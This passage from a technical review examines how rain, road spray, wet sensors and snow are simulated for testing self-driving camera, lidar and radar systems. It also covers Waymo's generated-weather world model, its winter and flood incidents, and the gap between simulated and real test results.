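where d is the distance in kilometres. At 50 millimetres an hour, 81 per cent of the light from an object 50 metres away still reaches the camera.

To draw the nearer drops, Halder and colleagues simulated the path of every drop at least 1 millimetre wide. They took a matching streak for each drop from an existing image library and stretched it to fit the path. A drop acts as a very wide-angle lens, so they coloured the streak with light from a 165-degree field of view. They had to estimate this light from the photograph. Finally, they restored the photograph's original average brightness, as a camera's automatic exposure would.

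Halder and colleagues asked 35 people to rate the realism of their simulated rain. On a scale from 0 to 1, their images scored 0.57, compared with 0.41 for the best earlier method and 0.78 for real photographs. The simulated rain lowered the scores of object detectors by about 15 per cent and those of programs that label every pixel by about 60 per cent. Training with it improved results on real rainy images. But no labelled collection of real images with known rain intensities existed at the time, so they could not check whether simulated rain of 100 millimetres an hour lowered scores as much as real rain of the same intensity.

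Their method adds drops but leaves the road dry. *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, a follow-up from 2020, therefore combined the simulated drops with a neural network that makes the whole image look rainy. Wang and colleagues take a similar approach in three dimensions. They reconstruct a street from real recordings as a cloud of small translucent blobs, then add more blobs for streaks and haze. An image generator fine-tuned on clear and rainy photographs makes the street look wet. The intensity setting changes only the streaks and haze, not how wet the road looks.

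GSRAIN also appears to simulate slightly lighter rain than its labels indicate. Combining the published drop counts, sizes and speeds gives about 0.8, 6.6 and 11.0 millimetres an hour for the settings labelled 1.2, 8.5 and 12.

Wang and colleagues used their scenes to test UniAD, a driving system that plans a path directly from camera images. When another car cut in, UniAD avoided a collision in clear weather and at the lightest rain setting but crashed at the two heavier ones. The minimum time to collision in clear weather was only 0.11 seconds, so a tiny disturbance could have caused the crashes. When UniAD approached a stationary car, it never crashed, and the closest call came at 8.5 millimetres an hour, not at 12. Wang and colleagues did not repeat these scenarios in real rain. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*,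 a review of 235 studies, that making a simulation more realistic does not by itself show that its test results match those in reality.

Neither Halder's method nor GSRAIN puts drops on the lens or windscreen, where they can do much more harm than in the air. A 3-millimetre drop on glass 5 centimetres from the TWICE camera's lens would span about 100 pixels, roughly six times the width of a pedestrian 50 metres away. The drop would be out of focus, so it would blur the pedestrian more than hide them. *Simulation of LIDAR sensors in real environmental conditions* (Vargas Rivero, 2024) describes two ways to simulate such drops. Engineers can model each drop as a small dome of water and calculate how it bends light, or save time by overlaying a ready-made picture of drops.

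### Rain in lidar data

Like fog, falling rain weakens lidar echoes and creates false points, but its effect is usually smaller. By Marshall and Palmer's formula, the echo from a car 100 metres away keeps about 73 per cent of its strength when rain falls at 10 millimetres an hour. A simulator can apply this loss to each point and add false points at random.

Vargas Rivero left a lidar outdoors for nine months, pointing at a car park, to find out where a simulation should place false points. Rain, fog and snow all produced false points up to about 5 metres from the sensor. Many were within the first 50 centimetres, mainly because light bounced around inside the sensor's cover. A model based only on drops in the air would not produce these points. The sensor was stationary, so the measurements leave out the water that a moving car drives into and the spray from traffic ahead.

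### Spray from other vehicles

Spray needs only a wet road, so it continues after the rain stops. *Simulating Road Spray Effects in Automotive Lidar Sensor Models* (Linnhoff, Scheuble and colleagues, 2022) cites figures of up to 100 occurrences of wet roads a year, compared with 5 of heavy rain and 12 of dense fog. A spray cloud can produce lidar points in an L shape, like the back and side of a car, according to *Data Augmentation of Automotive LIDAR Point Clouds under Adverse Weather Situations*. A system that mistakes the cloud for a car may brake for no reason. Filtering out such points too aggressively may cause it to miss a real car.

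Vargas Rivero, Gerbich and colleagues describe the first real-time simulation of spray for lidar in *The Effect of Spray Water on an Automotive LIDAR Sensor* (2022). They drove one car behind another on a flooded track at 39 to 60 kilometres an hour and measured the water's depth. They also recorded spray on motorways on three rainy days, at about 89 kilometres an hour.

In the simulation, the wheels throw out particles that wind and air resistance then slow down or push aside. Each particle represents a group of drops dense enough to cause one lidar point, which greatly reduces the number of particles. Each frame takes 40 to 240 milliseconds to calculate, so the slowest frames run at only about four a second.

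Vargas Rivero and colleagues compared where real and simulated points fell over many frames. The correlation was about 0.7 at lower speeds but only 0.5 at higher speeds, where a detection error is more dangerous. Linnhoff and colleagues object that adding up many frames hides the uneven structure of the spray in each one. In their own recordings, made with a sharper lidar, the points formed distinct clumps, which held 84 per cent of the points in one scan. This matters because a detector has to react to single frames, and a clump looks more like an object than an even mist does.

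Linnhoff and colleagues built a model that generates clumps of spray behind each vehicle, moves them with the air and gradually dissolves them. They calibrated it with a compact car and a large van driving over a wet track at 50 to 130 kilometres an hour. The model generally produced a realistic number of false points, but too few for the van at 100 and 110 kilometres an hour on the wettest road. It also weakened the laser too little between about 80 and 110 kilometres an hour, and both errors make the simulated spray easier for perception systems to handle than real spray.

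They then trained lidar detectors with the simulated spray and tested them on 1,463 frames of real spray. One detector's average precision rose by more than 17 percentage points on wet roads and by 8 on a road they had flooded. As with fog, this is evidence that the simulation helps train detectors, but not that tests run in it give correct results.

Linnhoff and colleagues found that spray attenuates the laser by about 0.02 per metre. They equate this to rain of about 3 millimetres an hour, citing another group's lidar measurements. Marshall and Palmer's formula gives only about 0.0007 per metre for such rain, less than a twenty-fifth as much. The lidar measurements may include losses from water on the sensor or other causes that the formula leaves out. Whatever the reason, two simulators can use the same rain intensity and drop sizes and still produce very different lidar detections.

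Radar works much better in spray. Vargas Rivero cites a loss of about 0.1 decibels per metre, or 1 decibel for a spray cloud 10 metres long, which is unlikely to hide a vehicle. Linnhoff and colleagues checked the labels in their spray recordings by using radar to confirm which lidar detections were real vehicles.

### Wet sensors and wet roads

Water on the sensor itself can be worse than rain or spray in the air. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) describes tests with a portable machine that sprays a car's sensors. In one test, a thin film of water in front of a lidar removed 96 per cent of the measurable points, but the same spray did not affect the radar. The effect depends strongly on the shape and material of the lidar's cover, so a model calibrated on one lidar may not suit another.

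Covers also get dirty as they dry. Vargas Rivero mounted lidar covers on the front of a car for 12 days of driving and replaced them every two days. The worst cover, from a period of alternating sun and rain, let through up to 34.6 per cent less light than a clean one. It also increased the spread of the distance measurements by 81.8 per cent. A half-minute test that starts with clean sensors will not reproduce this buildup of dirt.

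A wet road changes what sensors receive even when the air is clear. Its smooth film of water reflects laser beams away like a mirror, so the lidar loses many of its points on the road surface. The main problem for cameras is glare. *SemanticSpray++* (2024), a labelled dataset of camera, lidar and radar recordings from wet roads, includes images in which sunlight reflected from the road hides the vehicle ahead. In others, spray blurs the vehicle or a wiper covers it.

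These effects often occur together. When a lorry overtakes on a wet motorway, its spray fills the air, coats the lidar and covers the windscreen until the wipers clear it. Vargas Rivero proposes adding each effect separately, with one model for the sensor's cover, one for the air and one for spray from vehicles. Engineers would still have to make one passing lorry trigger all three at the right time.

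## ROADVIEW and the modelling of snow from winter measurements

ROADVIEW, the European project that measured CARISSMA's uneven sprinkler rain, also worked on snow. It ran from 2022 to 2026 with 15 partners in seven countries and a budget of €9.7 million, and presented its results in August 2026, according to CCAM's *ROADVIEW Advances Automated Driving in Rain, Fog and Snow*. One aim was to build noise models, the parts of sensor models that add the errors caused by bad weather to clean simulated data. The partners could make rain and fog on demand, but for snow they had to wait for winter in Finland.

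### Measuring rain and fog for REHEARSE

To build the noise models, ROADVIEW recorded the REHEARSE dataset at two sites, CARISSMA's outdoor track and Cerema's fog and rain chamber. According to the *REHEARSE* paper, the sites complement each other because the chamber produces heavier rain and the track offers longer distances.

ROADVIEW's *Test Sites* reports that 20 sprinklers watered part of the track at CARISSMA, where the team placed targets 27, 55, 82 and 109 metres from the sensors. In the chamber, the targets stood 10, 19 and 28 metres away at night and 15 metres away by day. The chamber can produce up to 180 millimetres of rain an hour, well above the 120 that ROADVIEW gives for the peak of a severe European thunderstorm.

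The sensors included a lidar, a colour camera, a thermal camera and a 4D radar, which measures an object's height as well as its distance, direction and speed. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025), an extension of the dataset, reports that the team also recorded drop sizes, wind and visibility.

To fit a simple lidar model, engineers can compare the echoes from the same target in dry air and in rain. If the rain is even, the share of the echo that remains at distance d is

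k · e^(−2bd)

where b is the attenuation coefficient of the rain and k covers losses that do not depend on distance, such as those from water on the sensor. Suppose the lidar keeps 80 per cent of the echo at 27 metres and 62 per cent at 109 metres. Solving the two equations gives a b of about 0.0016 per metre and a k of 0.87, so water on the sensor or the target removes 13 per cent of the signal at any distance.

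With only the nearer target, engineers could not separate the two losses. If they attributed all of the loss at 27 metres to the air, b would come out at 0.0041, and the model would predict only 41 per cent of the echo at 109 metres. Measurements in a short chamber can lead to the same error.

*Robust Automated Driving in Extreme Weather*, the European Commission's CORDIS list of the project's publications, includes libraries of physics-based and statistical noise models. A physics-based model uses equations like the one above, so engineers can apply it to rain they have not measured, though they risk extrapolating too far. A statistical model reproduces how often each error occurred in the recordings. It can include effects nobody has explained, but it is only reliable for sensors and weather similar to those in the recordings.

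### Noise models on the test bench

In a laboratory test, the driving simulator computes a clean image or lidar scan. The noise model then lowers the contrast, weakens echoes or adds false points, and the test bench sends the result to the real vehicle hardware by cable or over the air, as in TWICE. In a closed-loop test, these steps repeat for every frame.

ROADVIEW calls this X-in-the-loop testing, where X can be anything from a program to a complete car. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, hardware-in-the-loop and vehicle-in-the-loop benches were operating by August 2025 at TH Ingolstadt, which runs CARISSMA. They used camera and lidar models, while the TWICE bench had no lidar, and digital twins of some of the test sites. The project also developed a noise model for 4D radar, which could supply the weather effects that seem to be missing from TWICE's laboratory radar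 data.

Connected Automated Driving's *Testing Automated Driving in Extreme Conditions* (March 2026) reported that demonstrations had confirmed the approach also works beyond passenger cars. CORDIS describes the noise models as validated. But it gives no figure for how often a bench test and the matching test in real weather led to the same verdict, so passing the bench test is weak evidence of safety.

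### How snow differs from rain and fog

Neither REHEARSE site makes snow, so engineers have to fit and check snow models using natural snowfall, which they cannot stop for a clear-weather comparison.

Falling snowflakes return false lidar echoes. Snow on the ground hides markings and kerbs, and ploughs pile it up where the map shows a flat verge. Snow and ice can also block a sensor. Aksoy (2025), who coordinated ROADVIEW, presented tests in which wet, sticky snow covered a flat shield in front of a sensor during driving. The snow also degraded the radar, but more gradually.

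Falling snow is harder to describe than rain because the usual formula for flake sizes gives the diameter of the drop each flake would melt into, not of the flake itself. *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025), a system for vehicles that share lidar data, therefore multiplies these diameters by a factor between 1 and 5. Low factors represent wet, compact snow and high ones dry, branching flakes. A flake with five times the diameter blocks 25 times as much light with the same amount of water, so two simulations with the same snowfall rate can differ greatly in how much light the snow blocks.

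### Simulating snowflakes in lidar data

Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, followed their fog program with one for snow. The fog program treats the air as a uniform medium, while the snow program places individual flakes. It processes a clear-weather scan as follows:

1. For each of the lidar's lasers, it scatters flakes at random over a flat plane around the sensor. It treats them as opaque balls that cannot overlap. The snowfall rate, usually up to 2.5 millimetres of melted water an hour, determines how many there are and how large they are.
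2. For each point in the scan, it finds the flakes that cut the beam between the sensor and the target. If there are none, the point stays as it was.
3. It calculates the share f of the beam that each flake intercepts, allowing for flakes that hide behind others. The rest of the beam reaches the target.
4. It calculates the strength of each echo, which is proportional to ρf/r², where ρ is the reflectivity of the flake or target and r is its distance. It also reduces the echoes of flakes very close to the lidar, because they are partly outside the receiver's view.
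5. It adds the echoes together. Each is about 3 metres long, so those from neighbouring flakes overlap and can form a higher peak.
6. It keeps only the highest peak. If that peak comes from the target, the point stays in place but becomes dimmer. If it comes from snow, the program moves the point to that distance and the target disappears from this beam.

Suppose the beam widens by 3 millimetres per metre, and a flake 3 millimetres wide is as reflective as a target 50 metres away. At 5 metres, the flake covers a fifth of the beam's width, leaving four fifths for the target. The flake's echo is proportional to 0.2/5², or 0.008, and the target's to 0.8/50², or 0.00032, so the program moves the point to the flake. At 20 metres, the flake covers a twentieth of the width and its echo is a third as strong as the target's, so the point stays where it is.

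This example also shows a weakness of working in a flat plane. A real flake covers part of the beam's area rather than part of its width, so at 5 metres it would block about 4 per cent of the light instead of 20. By this rough calculation, a simulated flake can hide the target from up to about 14 metres away, but a real one only from up to about 7. The simulation may therefore place some false points too far from the car.

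Snowfall often leaves the road wet, so the researchers added a second program for the ground. It calculates how many road points become too weak to detect because of a thin film of water. In their real recordings, wetness was the main reason road points were missing. The program covers only wet roads, not snow-covered ones.

Detectors trained with the simulated snow did better on real snowy recordings than those trained only on clear weather or with earlier simulations. As with fog and spray, this result supports using the program to train detectors, but not to test them.

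Newer work combines equations with machine learning. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) criticises purely physical models for oversimplifying how lidar interacts with variable weather. It proposes physics-informed learning, in which a model learns from data under physical constraints. The researchers plan to release KITTI-Snow, which adds simulated snow to the widely used KITTI driving recordings. A learned model might reproduce effects nobody has written an equation for, but developers would still have to test it on snow and sensors absent from its training data.

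### Comparing the simulations with real snow

Measurements in real snow support the basic mechanism. In February 2024, the Sim4CamSens project recorded 30 seconds of lidar data in heavy snowfall. TechWorks' *The Effect of Snow on LiDAR Performance* reports that the average distance of the points and their spread were both smaller than in clear weather. A program that moves points from distant objects to nearby flakes would produce the same pattern, but so would many less accurate programs.

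In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) sorted lidar scans from two collections of real winter recordings, WADS-3D from Michigan and CADC from Canada, by the number of points that came from falling snow. They then ran five detectors on the scans. In both collections, the detectors found cars more accurately in the scans with heavier snow, whereas simulations usually predict that detection gets steadily worse as snowfall increases.

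| | WADS-3D | CADC |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of points from falling snow | 8.97% | 6.71% |
| Highest share | 28.34% | 21.38% |
| Average gain in accuracy after removing those points | 6.72% | Negligible |

The last row shows that the flakes themselves did not help, since removing them improved the results in WADS-3D. The detectors still did better in the scans from heavier snowfall, where cars had more lidar points on them. The best predictors of whether a detector found a car were the number of points on it and its distance. Snowfall intensity had almost no predictive value.

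Yang and Bos suggest that snow on the cars explains the extra points. Snow makes a car slightly larger and scatters laser light back to the sensor, while glossy paint reflects much of that light away. They did not measure the snow on the cars, so this remains a hypothesis. The cars in the heavy-snowfall scans may be easier to detect for other reasons.

If the hypothesis is correct, a simulation that adds flakes in front of clean cars underestimates how well cars can be detected. The result may not apply to pedestrians, whom the study did not include and who carry less snow than a parked car. Yang and Bos also cite an earlier analysis in which heavy snow cut vehicle detection by up to 50 per cent. They object that it merged recordings from different lidars, so differences between the sensors may explain some of the drop.

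The benefit of removing snow points also varies between studies. CCAM reports that ROADVIEW's filter for rain, fog and snow improved object detection by up to 2 per cent and the labelling of individual points by about 5 per cent. A developer who tests such a filter only in simulated snow could easily overestimate its benefit, because the simulated flakes may be more numerous or easier to recognise than real ones.

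### Snow on the road

Few of these simulations include snow on the ground. One that does is *SnowyLane* (2025), a synthetic dataset for lane detection. It uses a new map of German rural roads, built for CARLA, with three levels of snow. At the lowest level, the surroundings are white, but the road is only wet and its markings are visible. At the middle level, the road has tyre tracks, and snow covers parts of the markings at its edges. At the highest level, no asphalt or markings are visible.

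The developers could also automatically place heaps of ploughed snow and delineators, the posts that mark the edge of the road. The posts are useful in a test because they stay visible when the road markings disappear. However, the map is generic rather than a twin of a real road.

### Finnish winter tests and the Sodankylä twin

The Finnish Geospatial Research Institute (FGI) worked on ROADVIEW's problems with winter roads. *Näillä uusilla menetelmillä itseajavista autoista voidaan kehittää entistä luotettavampia* (2026), a November article in the Finnish motoring magazine Moottori, describes its part. In January 2026, FGI and two partners tested their systems in Lapland. FGI's software uses camera images to estimate how slippery a road is, based on the thickness of the water, snow and ice on it. Its second system finds the car's position with a detailed map, without satellites. The National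 Land Survey of Finland's *Autonomous vehicles passed Lapland’s winter test* reports that all the technologies passed, but gives no error rates or criteria for passing.

FGI also offers simulated weather for testing such positioning software. *Adverse Weather Kitti 360* (Vezeteu, 2024) adds snow, rain and fog to the lidar scans of nine long drives from KITTI-360, which was recorded in clear weather. The car's true path is known, and a mask marks every point that the simulated weather changed. Developers can therefore check which points a snow filter should have removed, whereas in real snow annotators have to judge which points are flakes.

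But the roadside in these scans is free of snow. Developers can use the data to test whether false points from snowflakes disrupt a positioning system, but not whether the system loses its position when snowbanks hide the kerbs and walls on its map. *S2R-Bench* (2025) provides both real and simulated recordings of light and moderate snow, so developers can run the same software on each.

A Finnish digital twin could eventually cover the whole scene. In *The Concept of a Digital Twin in the Arctic Environment*, Pikkarainen, Sukuvaara and colleagues (2026) describe a virtual copy of the Finnish Meteorological Institute's test track in Sodankylä, Lapland, which they built from laser scans and 360-degree images. The twin follows the position of a real vehicle driving around the track and receives measurements from two roadside weather stations.

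In their abstract, they write that they use data from past test runs to calibrate and validate the twin, so that its simulated sensors match real observations. Their conclusions describe an earlier stage. They have measurements of the track's communication systems and know the accuracy of their weather instruments, but have "not yet brought this data" into the twin. They also lack comprehensive measurements of how the sensors perform in different weather, and users cannot yet change the weather settings.

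The twin currently reproduces the track and, to some extent, its current weather, but not how snow affects the sensors. Pikkarainen and colleagues list snow on camera lenses and lidar covers, and the changed reflectivity of snowy ground, among the effects their software could model. One planned scenario uses friction measured on a particular day to calculate braking distances. Engineers could check these distances by braking a real car on the track, which would be a good first test of the twin.

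### Long-term outdoor recordings

Researchers elsewhere can check their snow models against a public dataset from the Technical University of Darmstadt. For *Environmental Conditions in Lidar and Radar Data*, Linnhoff, Hofrichter and colleagues (2022) left sensors outdoors in a fixed position for a long period and recorded the weather at the same time. The data cover snow, rain, fog and direct sunlight. The compressed snow files total about 16 gigabytes, less than a third the size of the rain files.

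Because the sensors did not move, engineers can compare the same background in clear air and in snow. They can feed the measured weather into a snow model, then check whether it produces the right number of false points at the right distances and weakens echoes from fixed objects by the right amount. TechWorks' *Weather measurements for the winter test campaign* warns that conditions can vary considerably even within a small test site and over a short time, so a mismatch may come from errors in the weather readings rather than the model.

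A good match would support only the model of falling snow, because a stationary sensor collects snow and slush on its cover differently from one on a moving car.

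## Waymo's generated weather and its winter road tests

The simulators described so far mostly calculate weather from equations or imitate recorded errors. Waymo, an Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in more than ten cities, also uses a neural network that has learned from video what rain, fog and snow look like. The company also tests its cars in real snow, and it suspends taxi service when storms threaten to flood the streets.

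### The Waymo World Model

A world model is a neural network that generates successive views of an environment and responds to the user's actions. In *The Waymo World Model* (2026), Waymo announced one based on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory. Genie 3 generates 24 images a second at 720p and keeps a scene consistent for minutes, according to *Genie 3*, NeurIPS's summary of a conference keynote. Users can change the scene with typed instructions while the model runs.

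Waymo argues that most self-driving companies limit what their simulation models can learn by training them only on their own road recordings. Waymo started with Genie 3, which had already learned from an extremely large and varied set of videos, and trained it further to produce camera images as well as lidar data like that from Waymo's own sensors.

Engineers set the weather in a simulated scene by typing a request. Waymo shows cloudy, foggy, rainy, snowy and sunny versions of a scene. Its other examples include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a palm-lined street under snow, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Engineers can also specify the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users, or supply the car's driving inputs and see how the scene changes.

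A scene can also start from a real recording. In one example, the simulation follows a real event, then switches to generated camera and lidar data while Waymo's software evades a car driving the wrong way. The network can convert ordinary dashcam videos too, and Waymo's examples include footage from Norway and Death Valley.

Waymo calls the results "hyper-realistic" and says they create a more rigorous safety benchmark. Its post includes no accuracy figures for the images or lidar data to validate these claims, and no comparison of test outcomes in generated and real weather.

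### What generation makes easier

A generator can cover a whole street in snow at once because it has learned from many examples of snowy streets. Most of the snow programs in the previous section add flakes or wet the road but leave the kerbs, roofs and parked cars bare, and someone has to build each further effect by hand.

Waymo's generator can also keep the layout of a real drive and change only the weather, so engineers can check whether the car's decisions change. If the car brakes or steers differently, the generator can produce the view from its new position. Methods that reconstruct a street from recordings, as GSRAIN does, break down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, because the cameras never recorded what was there. Waymo's generator fills these gaps with plausible scenery that may not match the real street.

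Waymo says its software has driven billions of miles in simulation, compared with nearly 200 million driverless miles on real roads. It has also made a more efficient version of the world model for longer scenes, such as driving down a narrow lane with oncoming traffic. The scale and variety of these simulations help find faults.

### What a generated scene can get wrong

The word "foggy" does not specify a visibility. FogDrive uses formulas to calculate both the camera contrast and the lidar echo from one attenuation coefficient. A neural network that imitates recordings has no such formula, so engineers have to measure the fog after the network generates it.

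They could start by comparing the clear and foggy versions of a scene. If a road sign 20 metres away keeps 55 per cent of its contrast in the fog, which corresponds to a visibility of 100 metres, a similar sign 60 metres away should keep about 17 per cent. If the farther sign keeps 30 per cent, its contrast corresponds to a visibility of 150 metres, so the fog is too thin where detection is hardest.

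The lidar data need the same check. With a visibility of 100 metres, the echo from a car 50 metres away should have 5 per cent of its clear-air strength. If the network produces an echo with 20 per cent, the lidar data match fog with a visibility of about 186 metres, while the camera images show much thicker fog. A system that combines the two sensors could then pass the test by relying on lidar data that are clearer than they would be in real fog.

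Such errors may be most likely in rare weather. A network can learn what a blizzard looks like from internet videos, but it has to learn lidar echoes from vehicles that carry lidar. By October 2025 Waymo had driven more than 100 million driverless miles and tens of thousands of miles in snow, or less than one mile in snow for every thousand driverless miles. It probably has no lidar recordings of a tropical street under snow.

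Dashcam conversion has the same weakness because the dashcam recorded no lidar data, so the network has to generate every lidar return. Waymo says this method offers the highest degree of realism and factuality because the simulation comes from actual footage. Lambertenghi and colleagues classify sensor data as synthetic even when a model has learned its appearance from real measurements.

Waymo's cars also carry radar, but the company does not mention radar among the network's outputs. Fog affects radar less than the cars' other sensors, so a test without radar could be too pessimistic. If Waymo adds radar data from another program, that program has to place every object where the network placed it.

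Uncertain object positions also make scoring difficult. A conventional simulator records exactly where it put each pedestrian. A generator may follow the requested layout imperfectly, and in fog it can be hard to tell whether it drew a pedestrian at all. Suppose engineers request 1,000 pedestrians and a detector misses 50. If the generator never drew 40 of those, the detector missed 10 of 960, or about 1 per cent instead of 5. The generator could also draw pedestrians too clearly for the fog, which would make the detector seem better than it is.

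Small errors in a generated image matter most for small, distant objects. In a 720p image with a 60-degree field of view, a pedestrian half a metre wide and 100 metres away is only five or six pixels wide. Waymo does not give the resolution of its own version of the model, which may be higher than Genie 3's 720p.

A closed-loop test on a snowy road needs a realistic value for the tyres' grip as well as a picture of the road, because the picture does not determine how slippery it is. Waymo does not explain how its simulation chooses this value.

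### Metamorphic testing with generated snow

When a generator changes an image, testers often do not know the correct driving decision for the new one. Metamorphic testing gets around this by checking whether the system's decisions are consistent. If snow falls on a bend, for example, the steering angle should stay almost the same. For an original image x and its snowy version x′, the system S passes if

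|S(x) − S(x′)| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest difference that the testers accept.

In *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025) made the altered images with Stable Diffusion XL, a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing random noise in small steps, guided by a text description. To edit an existing image, the model adds some noise and then removes it. The researchers set the editing strength to 0.2, where 0 leaves the image unchanged and 1 replaces it almost entirely.

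They edited the images in three ways, each meant to keep the direction of the lane the same. They altered the background, added snow that partly hid the road, or narrowed the lane. They then used the test as a crash warning, which raised an alarm if the driving software's outputs for the original and edited images differed too much.

The driving software was DAVE-2, a small neural network that turns a camera image directly into a steering command. It uses no lidar or radar and does not produce a list of objects. The researchers trained it in the Udacity simulator, a simple driving program, and tested it on recordings from the same simulator, including 196 crashes. They call their method a digital twin, but neither the road nor the car is a measured copy of a real one.

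The table compares their results with those of the best version of SelfOracle, an earlier method that warns when an image looks unfamiliar. Precision is the share of alarms that correctly predicted a crash.

| Method | Crashes predicted | False alarms | Cases without a crash | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered background | 137 | 77 | 480 | 16.0% | 0.640 |
| Added snow | 141 | 72 | 480 | 15.0% | 0.662 |
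| Narrowed lane | 135 | 87 | 480 | 18.1% | 0.608 |
| SelfOracle | 108 | 183 | 2,848 | 6.4% | 0.371 |

The snow test predicted more crashes than the other methods, but its false alarm rate was more than twice SelfOracle's. Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique nevertheless conclude that it is less prone to false alarms. Its precision was higher only because the researchers tested it on far fewer cases without a crash. At the same false alarm rate, 2,848 such cases would have produced about 427 false alarms and a precision of 0.25, well below SelfOracle's 0.371. SelfOracle might also predict more crashes if its users let it raise more alarms.

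The results also show little about snow. Altering the background predicted only four fewer crashes, so almost any minor edit may expose a network that is about to fail. The researchers did not compare the generated snow with real snow, or check whether images that confused DAVE-2 would confuse a more capable system.

The consistency rule suits steering but not speed, because a car should slow down on snow. A system that steers towards the kerb in both clear weather and snow would also pass, because its steering is consistent. Metamorphic testing can find faults without a known correct answer, but a pass is weak evidence of safety.

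### Preparing for real snow

The Denver Gazette (2025) reported in September that Waymo's director of product management, David Margines, had told Boston officials that the company had "not yet validated" its system for driverless operation in snow. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), published in October, describes how the company planned to validate it.

Waymo began preparing by driving on real roads in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It used recordings from these drives to train its software to distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road. When a car detects poor grip, it adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking. Heating elements and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear. The cars also share weather information with other Waymo cars in the same city.

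Waymo's engineers expose the cars to extreme situations on closed courses, such as losing grip on ice, and test the hardware in a snow chamber. The company also runs simulations all year, which cover events too rare to wait for. One example is a snow-covered Bourbon Street in New Orleans, based on the city's exceptional snowfall of early 2025. Waymo does not say whether it used an early version of the World Model for this scene.

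Waymo expands its service in stages after its own safety process has approved the system, and it sets rules about the local conditions in which the cars may operate. The safety process combines several kinds of evidence, so other evidence could reveal a mistake in the simulation. But Waymo does not publish its criteria for passing or any comparison between simulated and real tests in snow.

The tests continued through the next winter. In a February post about its return to Boston, Waymo (2026) said it was still validating its latest system in some of the snowiest US cities. Westword, a Denver newspaper, reported that on 3 March Waymo released videos of its cars driving in snow in Denver, Detroit, New York and elsewhere. Conditions varied, and in Philadelphia the car drove along a freshly ploughed street with a light dusting of snow, according to PhillyVoice. Waymo's tests in that city had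 a driver on board. Selected videos show that the system can handle some snowy roads, but not how often it fails or a human has to intervene.

Denver is the most important case so far. In July, Waymo (2026) announced in its *From the road* update that driverless rides there would initially be for employees only. The service opened to the public on 1 September, as Blyn (2026) reported in *Driverless Waymo taxis now available for booking in Denver*. Denver gets about 56 inches (142 centimetres) of snow a year, compared with less than 5 inches in Nashville, previously the coldest city with a Waymo service. But Waymo did not say whether the cars would drive in snow, according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*.

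Waymo can open in a snowy city before it carries passengers through snow without a driver. In October, experts quoted in Hughes's *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* (2026) said that Waymo would need more training data and time to adjust to snow. In November, WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) treated the Detroit winter as a test still to come.

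A winter in Denver would let Waymo compare its generated snow with real snow. Engineers could use the World Model to add snow to a clear-weather recording of a street, then run the perception system on the result. After a real snowfall, they could drive the same street and check whether detection distances fell by as much as they did in the generated snow. The traffic would differ, so they would need many streets or objects that stay in place, such as signs and parked cars.

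### Floods, recalls and pauses

Waymo's most serious reported weather problem of 2026 involved floodwater. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept the car away, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

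Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its vehicles capable of driverless operation. On the day of the incident, it had already applied an interim remedy by changing their maps and restricting driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA noted in a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the final remedy was still under development, and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

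In this case the car detected the water and then made the wrong decision. The software would have passed an open-loop test that scored only detection. A closed-loop test could have revealed the fault, but only if the simulated flood was on a fast road and engineers had specified its depth or required the car to stop. The flooded cul-de-sac that Waymo had shown in February does not test that combination.

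Despite the interim restrictions, another empty Waymo car got stuck in a flood during a downpour in Atlanta in May, and the storm stranded at least one more. The company paused its service there and in Texas, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026). Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported that the pause affected five cities.

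Self-driving cars can also obstruct traffic by stopping. Several Waymo cars did so in San Francisco in 2023 when they pulled over during heavy fog. On 18 November 2026, a Waymo car stopped in front of floodwater on the city's Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Stopping was safer than driving into the water, but a test that counts only collisions would miss the obstruction.

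The flood disabled another Waymo car elsewhere in San Francisco that day. Waymo said that it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m.

The following week, Waymo acted earlier, pausing its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on 23 November because of forecasts of severe storms and unusually high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). It had also paused in San Francisco on Christmas Day 2025 after a flash flood warning, according to Small's *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas* (2025).

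These pauses protect passengers and other road users, but they leave Waymo with little driverless mileage in the worst storms. A good safety record over nearly 200 million miles is therefore weak evidence of how the cars would perform in those storms, and it provides few real results for checking the simulated ones.

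## Whether results in simulation hold in reality

Waymo has published no comparison of its simulated and real tests in bad weather, but academic researchers have studied the simulation-to-reality gap for years. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) called the gap "an emerging topic of great importance". A review from October 2026 covers 235 studies of it. Most try to make simulations more realistic, and very few report whether a system that passed in simulation also passed in reality.

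### What researchers have measured

For the 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of scientific literature, for work published in English since 2018. The search returned 4,195 publications. They removed 1,009 that had no verifiable peer review, and three reviewers screened the rest.

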